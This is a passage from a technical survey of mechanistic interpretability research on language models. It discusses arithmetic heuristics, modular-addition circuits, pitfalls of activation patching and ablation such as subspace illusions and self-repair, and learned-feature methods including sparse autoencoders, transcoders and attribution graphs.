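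Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did examine activations. They gave four models bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. The models' accuracy varied widely:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

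The two weaker models look better at division than they are, because only the integer part of the result counts and half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

In Llama 3 8B, three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. A linear classifier can read the answer only at that position, from layer 16 onwards. In these layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation, although the set differed between operations.

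Plotting each neuron's activation against the two numbers showed that most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder (such as when the first number is even), a digit pattern (such as a 5 in the tens place of the result) or two equal numbers. Several weak rules can together identify an answer. For 226 − 68, rules for results between 150 and 180 and results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results below 160 would then leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a bag of heuristics. It resembles the additive account of factual recall, in which no single component identifies the answer.

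An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but the test was lenient. The researchers wrote the rules after inspecting the neurons, the list contains many overlapping ranges and remainders, and a 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest prompts and a rule's prompts was enough to count as a match.

The ablations are stronger evidence because the rules could be used to predict which prompts would be most affected. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Ablating neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training tested,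 so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

The account explains the models' mistakes less well. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct logit was only slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

### Modular addition: a complete algorithm

Small transformers trained from scratch on modular addition can learn a method that works for every input. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with modulus 12, 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p for modulus p and some whole number k. It then adds the angles with the standard identities:

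cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A linear map can't multiply two inputs together, so the network's nonlinear parts, including the MLP, must compute these products. The last step gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. On the clock, with k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. With k = 5, the correct answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives the correct answer a total score of 2, its neighbours 0 and every other answer at most 1.

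The same formula covers all pairs of numbers, whereas a heuristic neuron covers one range or remainder. One plausible reason is that the small network has a single task, which a circle fits exactly. Hanna and colleagues cite a study in which such a network's number representations became orderly only when the network stopped overfitting and began to generalise.

Nikankin and colleagues consider it unclear whether algorithms from these small networks extend to general language models. But the contrast isn't absolute, because other researchers have found periodic features of numbers in pretrained models, and a 2025 paper cited by Hindupur and colleagues reports that language models use trigonometry to add. A neuron that detects remainders is also periodic, and Nikankin and colleagues treat periodic features as part of the bag of heuristics.

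### The first MLP as an extended embedding

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads and no MLPs, but a side experiment ablated the MLPs one at a time. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. Ablating the first MLP made this difference negative, while ablating any other single MLP had little effect.

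The first MLP runs before attention has moved much information between positions, so its output at "Anna" depends mostly on the token "Anna". This result therefore doesn't mean that the layer works out who receives the drink. Later layers read the token's embedding and this output together, so the first MLP in effect extends the embedding. To test whether name mover heads copy names, the same researchers applied the heads' OV matrices to the residual stream after the first MLP. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time.

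Nikankin and colleagues found the same role in Llama 3 8B and adopted the term "effective embedding" from the copy-suppression study. Some neurons in the first MLP fire on numbers above 100, others on numbers ending in 8, and one on numbers near 17 or 170. The arithmetic circuit still worked when they kept only the most important 1% of the layer's neurons.

Ablating the first MLP therefore degrades the information that later layers receive about which tokens are in the prompt. The effect shows that later layers depend on this information, as they do in almost any task. This probably also explains the strong effect of the first MLP at the number tokens in GPT-J.

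The later MLPs in GPT-2 small may matter more than the single ablations suggest. Ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, about as low as ablating the first one alone. Each may contribute a little, or they may compensate for one another. Alternatively, ablating 11 MLPs at once may give the attention heads inputs unlike any in training.

A transformer can solve indirect object identification without MLPs. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names and no other words. A model with one layer and two attention heads reached perfect accuracy. If A is the right name and B the wrong one, the first head writes roughly A + B and the second roughly A − B, which add up to roughly 2A.

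This model had eight dimensions for a vocabulary of eight tokens, so it could represent every token separately and probably didn't need an extended embedding. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible prompts, so the perfect score doesn't show that the circuit generalises. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models have to perform many tasks at once. The experiment shows that two heads can be enough for this task, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 performs the natural version without using its MLPs.

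### MLP outputs that apply a relation

Some MLP outputs seem to represent an operation rather than an answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. From examples in the prompt, the models had to infer a task such as naming capitals, converting words to upper case or forming the past tense. For a variety of these tasks, a key part of the mechanism was a vector added to the residual stream, typically by an MLP.

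The comparison is with word2vec, a 2013 method of representing words as vectors, in which the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is similar to the step from "China" to "Beijing". If an MLP writes a vector o that stands for this step, then

Poland + o ≈ Warsaw and China + o ≈ Beijing

An MLP can write o without storing the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, which would instead lie in how the model represents countries and cities. Ablating the MLP would still remove the answer "Beijing", so an experimenter could easily mistake the MLP for the place where the model stores the fact.

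Merullo and colleagues say only that models sometimes work this way. Yang and colleagues trained task vectors for similar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, and these acted more through the OV matrices of later heads than through MLPs. However, trained vectors may not work like those the model produces itself.

### What the templates leave out

In both the comparison and arithmetic circuits, attention heads copy the inputs to one position, where MLPs combine them using many neurons that each handle part of the problem. Nearly all the studies use short templates in which only the numbers or names change, which limits what they can find.

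In the greater-than study, the original and replacement sentences differed only in the start year, so path patching could not detect components that recognise the wording "lasted from … to". The circuit explains how GPT-2 compares two years but not how it determines that a comparison is needed, which is the step that fails on "ended … and started".

Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This hardly matters for Llama 3 8B, but for subtraction in Pythia-6.9B it leaves 4% of the prompts, and the model may handle those differently from the rest.

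The models in the heuristics study represent a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers into digits might use a different method. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, so its comparison neurons are not direct evidence for or against heuristics in its arithmetic.

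## How patching and ablation can mislead in these components

Patching can make a component look important when the model doesn't normally use it, and ablation can make an important component look unnecessary. Researchers have traced both errors to specific causes, which a few extra runs will often reveal.

### Directions that matter only when patched

A feature may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron, so researchers sometimes patch one direction within an activation and leave the rest alone. If a and b are a component's activations in runs A and B, and v is a direction of length one, patching run B from run A along v changes b to

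b + ((a − b) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the output by a route that the model never uses on its own. In a minimal example, the activations have two coordinates, (n, d), which are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The output ignores n and equals d, which is always 0 without a patch.

Suppose we now patch B from A along v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference a − b is (2, 0), and its projection onto v is (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the output moves from 0 to 1. Patching n alone or both coordinates in full gives (1, 0), and patching d alone gives (−1, 0), so the output stays at 0 in all three cases. The inputs differ only in n, which has no effect on the output. Patching along v uses that difference to change d, which can affect the output but never varies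 across inputs. The patch therefore gives d a value that neither input produces.

MLP activations are prone to this problem because they are wide. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so it has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes to the activations don't affect the MLP output. The neurons' activations also reflect information in the residual stream, and some of that information falls in the null space. This provides a direction n that carries information without affecting the output. The down-projection can write along any direction of the residual stream, which provides a direction d that can change the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, even if the MLP has no role in the task.

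They demonstrated this on the names task described earlier, where the model should complete "Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 carry a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and name mover heads in later layers use that signal to attend to the other name. MLP 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces a chosen change in the output. They then patched along this direction between sentences with the two names in opposite order, and measured the percentage by which the logit difference between the right and wrong names shrank. A 100% reduction means the two names have equal logits on average.

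| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| A direction in MLP 8's activations | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% |
| All of MLP 8's activations | −8% |
| A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers can't read | 127.5% |

The direction in MLP 8 loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model instead of hurting it. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. In a further control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is the most convincing evidence, because random weights can't have learned anything about names.

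### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the null-space test can also reject a direction that the model uses. They use a toy network from Makelov et al. with hidden values (x, 0, x) and an output of twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. Removing the null-space part of the third value's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

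This counterexample depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and after rescaling to that length the patch gives exactly 5. Rescaling therefore closes the gap in this case, although Wu and colleagues write that it would widen it. The rescaled test is still uninformative here, because a network with a single output number has only one direction outside the null space, so the misleading direction also passes.

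Wu and colleagues' criticism of the measurements is stronger. The patch in MLP 8 made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. A patch can shrink the logit difference without changing the model's answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the difference, but the model still chooses that name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. They also reported misleading directions for factual recall, but fitted each one to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a search may find a direction that merely makes the model output the other answer and works for no other fact. This objection doesn't apply to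 the names task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, patching MLP 8 changed the answer in about 4% of cases, and patching the residual stream changed it in about 70%. Both groups agree that MLP 8 carries little information about name order, but they disagree about how to describe a direction that still changes the answer when patched. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's geometry, since nothing forces activations to stay out of the null space. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might hold two real signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates. They think this is unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

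Whichever description is right, successfully patching a direction is poor evidence that the component carries the feature in an ordinary run. An experimenter can check by patching the whole component and repeating the patch without the direction's null-space part. Searching in the residual stream is safer, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position must go through it.

### Self-repair after an ablation

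Ablation is more likely to miss a component that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) used 1,209 factual prompts to compare two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model: the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the top token, and the fall in that logit after the layer was ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation also removes the layer's input to later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

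Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. When the researchers ablated attention in layer 18 on one prompt, attention in layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the top token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

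*Interpretability in the Wild*, which first described backup heads, suggested that they result from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

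Some of this repair happens without any later head or neuron responding. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the length of the stream. A head that favours the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the scale to S′. The change in the logit is then

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

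Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and treat the result as a rough indication. Elsewhere they give 30% as normalisation's share of the self-repair, which is a different ratio.

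MLP neurons that erase earlier outputs account for another part of the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. Often a few neurons do much of the erasing. In Llama-7B, one neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of a particular head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved vary across prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

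Erasure and backup both make the effect of an ablation smaller than the head's direct contribution. With erasure, the head's net contribution was 0.3, so the ablation measured it accurately and direct logit attribution overstated it. With backup, the head supplied the answer in the ordinary run, so the ablation understates its role. Comparing the later components' contributions before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases. An erasing neuron's contribution starts negative and moves towards zero, while a backup head's starts near zero and rises. Holding the final normalisation scale fixed keeps changes in that scale from affecting the comparison.

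Self-repair probably distorts measurements of individual components more than it disrupts searches for circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones an ablation identifies. Ablation may still miss borderline components and those with a full substitute, such as the redundant recall paths described earlier.

### Outputs that later layers erase

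Erasure can also make direct logit attribution credit a component that has nothing to do with the answer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which a head in the first layer writes a vector that six of the eight heads in the third layer remove. The share of the vector remaining in the residual stream was close to 1 until the third layer's attention and 0.12 after it. When they kept the vector out of the erasing heads' value inputs, 0.91 of it remained, so those heads do respond to what the first-layer head wrote.

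The researchers then chose tokens that the first head's output happens to favour, and wrote prompts that those tokens correctly complete. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the head substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head's score stayed the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so it can't have been using the prompt. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of other highly credited heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels such a constant bias, and checking the result with activation patching.

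That was one head in a small model, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports partial erasure across many layers of much larger ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between their contributions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention layer.

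A layer's opposition to the previous layer is a response to that layer's contribution. Doubling a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the removed contribution's direction instead, which resembles self-repair. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

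Much of the early evidence about patching comes from GPT-2, which lacks this pattern and whose neighbouring layers interfere with each other less. In the other model families, a feature found in one layer's output may be gone a layer later. One can check whether it survives by measuring how much of the vector remains in the residual stream at later layers, as Janiak and colleagues did.

### The value that replaces the activation

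An ablation result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 2 when it is singular, with both equally common, and each unit of activation raises the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 0.5. On a plural sentence, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 2, which is everything the neuron adds, including the part that is the same in every sentence. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.5, which measures how far this sentence departs from the average. Patching in the activation from a singular sentence lowers it by 1, and only this result measures how well the neuron distinguishes plural from singular.

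Zero ablation also disturbs the final normalisation most. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or neuron can be affected. Among the tokens to which the head contributed most, the final normalisation scale shrank on 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. They therefore advise against zero ablation.

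The choice of counterfactual prompt can also change which heads appear important. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the names task by how much patching each one hurt performance. A head in layer 5 that helps detect repetition ranked second when the counterfactual prompt had three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the prompt swapped the two original names. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so patching from it removes little of what this head contributes.

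### Components whose effects depend on one another

The same study gives a general account of why noising and denoising disagree. Let Y be the output, and compare four runs in which a component and the rest of the model are each clean or corrupted. The interaction between them is

Y(both clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(only the rest clean) + Y(neither clean)

and the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus this interaction. If the answer needs both, the four outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 1. If either is enough, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is −1. It is zero if everything downstream is linear, and tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

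Denoising ranks the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small first among heads, but noising ranks it twelfth. Patching this head restores 2.575 of the logit difference under denoising and removes only 0.294 under noising, an interaction of −2.281. Denoising also misses most of the heads that detect repetition, because their signal is of little use unless later heads are working normally. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, but 0.51 for the names task with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15 on the names task. Running both methods takes little extra work and shows when a ranking can't be trusted.

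Measuring heads one at a time doesn't predict what happens when several change together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The remaining heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Some of the heads labelled as backups also did not act as backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the researchers ablated the name movers.

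Even running both patching and ablation on each component leaves some interactions undetected. Suppose component B copies A, both are normally 0, and the output is either B or B + A(B − A). If we patch A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both formulas give 1. If we patch B to 1, A stays at 0, and both formulas still give 1. The formulas differ only if we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, which gives 0 under the first and −1 under the second. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out which interactions single patches miss in this way and proposes measuring B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A changed.

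Kadu and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, with one of the heads that signal name order as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, changing A altered the effect of a given change in B's output by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. For this pair of heads, at least, an effect measured with A in one state seems to hold when A changes. The large interactions above came from changing many components at once, whereas this experiment changed only one head upstream of the name mover, so the two results don't conflict. Kadu and colleagues call their result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

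### Relays that look like sources

Even a patch that avoids all these problems doesn't show where the model stores the information, because it replaces both what a component received from upstream and what the component added. A late MLP that only amplifies whichever city is already in the stream can therefore look like the source. Its output favours "Paris" on the Louvre prompt and "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt, although its weights are the same in both runs. Patching the residual stream is even less specific, because it replaces everything the embedding and earlier layers have written at that position.

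The severing test of Meng and colleagues shows which MLPs are necessary, but those MLPs might be retrieving the fact or only converting it into a form that later heads can use.

Patching between models instead of between prompts doesn't isolate a component's own contribution either. Sun and colleagues patched activations from a specialised model into its base model while both processed the same prompt. The patched activation still included whatever the specialised model's earlier layers supplied, so they treated components with a large effect as candidates for gathering and routing information. To test a component's own contribution, they transplanted its weights instead.

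## Neurons, learned features and weight components as units of analysis

Most of the studies so far measured or replaced layers, heads or neurons, which are the units built into the architecture. These may be the wrong units if a model stores facts in superposition, because each fact is then spread over many neurons. Some researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to interpret, or split the model's weights into new pieces. Others argue that neurons work well as units if they are selected properly.

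A layer can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they also arise when features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neuron axes. In a layer with two neurons, for instance, one feature might raise both neurons while another raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, but a rotation would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature, because the layer has more features than dimensions.

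### Looking up athletes' sports

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how neurons in Pythia-2.8B recall the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. Many people are called "Michael" or "Jordan", so recalling a sport usually requires the whole name, and the model can't store the answer with one token.

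The researchers first simplified the model. In its later layers, attention heads read the sport from the last token of the athlete's name. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with the OV matrix of one head in that layer, followed by the unembedding vectors of the three sports, lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Applied after layer 6, the same readout was already about 90% accurate. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, this amounts to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. This left five MLPs, in layers 2–6, that turn the sum into the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

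The Google DeepMind researchers then tested two explanations of what the five MLPs do. The simpler one is that single neurons recognise full names. A neuron that computes

ReLU(michael + jordan − 1)

where each input is 1 if that name is present and 0 otherwise, outputs 1 only if both names are present. Many such neurons could work side by side, each recognising several athletes and writing everything the model knows about them.

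All three predictions of this explanation failed. If neurons read the names directly, the five MLPs shouldn't depend on one another, but blocking the connections between them hurt performance, especially those from layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of ablating each neuron were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only exception was a moderate correlation between the effects for the year of his NBA draft and those for the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

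The last prediction was that the neurons that write the sport combine the two names themselves. To test this, the researchers compared a neuron's activation a on four names:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

Like the interaction between components described earlier, the excess is positive if the neuron requires both names and zero if it adds separate contributions from each. The median neuron's own nonlinearity produced about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

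The second explanation, "hash and lookup", addresses a problem with adding first-name and last-name vectors. The sum for Michael Jordan plus the sum for Tim Duncan equals the sum for Michael Duncan plus the sum for Tim Jordan, so a neuron that fires on both real players must also fire on at least one of the recombined names. Early MLPs could avoid this by scrambling (hashing) each sum into a vector nearly perpendicular to every other name's, so that later MLPs can look up each name separately.

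The evidence for the hashing explanation was mixed. As it predicts, the outputs of most of the MLPs were 60–70% of the way to having no additive structure. But a linear classifier could read the sport with steadily increasing accuracy through the early layers, whereas a pure hash would contain no readable information about sports. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations of the same names, although a hash should treat them alike. The researchers rejected the strict version of the explanation. They found it very hard to test a looser version, in which early layers mostly hash but also add some information about sports.

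One neuron, in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it fired more strongly on the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The cosine similarity between its input and output weights is 0.456, so it partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have written. After the directions carrying this signal were removed from its input weights, it still fired more strongly on the baseball player 83% of the time. But on Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping".

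The researchers think they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They suspect there is little to find, because no general rule connects names with sports, and a network that memorises arbitrary pairs doesn't need meaningful intermediate steps. They suggest treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying how later layers use its output. The facts they chose make this a hard test of neurons as units of analysis, and 1,500 athletes are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers. Training is more likely to produce interpretable neurons on a task with more structure, such as arithmetic or grammar.

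### Training a wider layer to imitate the MLP

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(x · eᵢ + cᵢ)

Each unit i is called a feature. Its encoder vector eᵢ determines when it is active, its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction it adds, and b and cᵢ are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

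loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

A larger λ makes fewer features active but the reconstruction less accurate.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders of this kind on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The largest had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% for an autoencoder with one million features.

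These features describe what the residual stream contains, but they don't show how an MLP computes one feature from another. Each connection between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it may run through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the input. A transcoder solves this problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but training compares its output with the MLP's output instead of with its own input:

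loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace connections between layers. Feature i in an earlier layer contributes to the input of feature j in a later layer at the same position by

fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor is the feature's activation on the given prompt. The second depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Geva and colleagues used the same division for neurons, with a dynamic coefficient and a static score. A contribution that passes through an attention head also depends on the attention weight and the head's OV matrix.

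The fixed factor lets researchers form hypotheses about a feature without looking at any text. In GPT-2 small, one feature in the first layer responds most strongly to the tokens "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Eastern European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to interpret a feature in layer 8 without reading the passages that activated it. They traced its inputs to features for an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it fires on semicolons between academic citations, which the passages then confirmed. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, a human judge found a pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a difference too small to favour either method.

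### Attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder is a single dictionary for the MLPs of the whole model. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the features of layer ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output as

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over layers k from the first to ℓ

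where Eₗ is the encoder matrix of layer ℓ, and Dₖₗ is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. If several layers keep reinforcing the same piece of information, one cross-layer feature can represent all of them, which keeps the resulting circuits smaller.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest of its dictionaries, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers had excluded those on which the model was at least 80% confident.

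To study a single prompt, they correct for this by adding back the reconstruction error at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features work like the model's own mechanisms.

The nodes of an attribution graph are active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output logits, and its edges are the contributions of earlier nodes to later ones. With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. Suppose three earlier features contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −0.4 to a feature, and an error node contributes 0.6. The total input is 2.5, of which the graph explains 1.9. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the remaining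 0.6 can't be traced further.

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, and researchers group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote that word's first letter in the correct position. Amplifying or suppressing features in the original model gave results mostly consistent with the graphs.

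Because its features can write to later layers, a cross-layer transcoder can also miss intermediate steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model computes "Texas" from "Dallas" in one layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in a later one. The transcoder could learn a feature that detects "Dallas" in the earlier layer and writes "Austin" directly into the output of the later one. The reconstruction would be correct, and the sparsity penalty would be lower because fewer features would be active, but the graph would show one step instead of two.

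### Greater-than with learned features

GPT-2 small has a greater-than circuit that favours end years later than the start year. Researchers had already traced this circuit to particular MLPs, which makes it a useful test for learned features. Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder on the most important of these, MLP 10. They ranked the transcoder's features and the MLP's neurons by how much their activations varied across start years, and kept only the top few of each. With fewer than 24 units, the features recovered more of the model's performance than the neurons did. The best features fired on start years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years, which is easier to understand than the uneven patterns of single neurons.

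Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the scores of all years about equally. The full transcoder also performed worse than the original MLP. The comparison may also be unfair to neurons, because a neuron whose activation varies a lot doesn't necessarily have much effect on the answer. Other studies have selected neurons by their effects instead.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to the same model and task, with less tidy results. Goodfire selected features from the attribution graph of one prompt with the start year 1711, then measured their effects on prompts with other start years. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted end years above 60, largely regardless of the start year. Another feature was active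 only for start years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. These two narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a mechanism that compares years.

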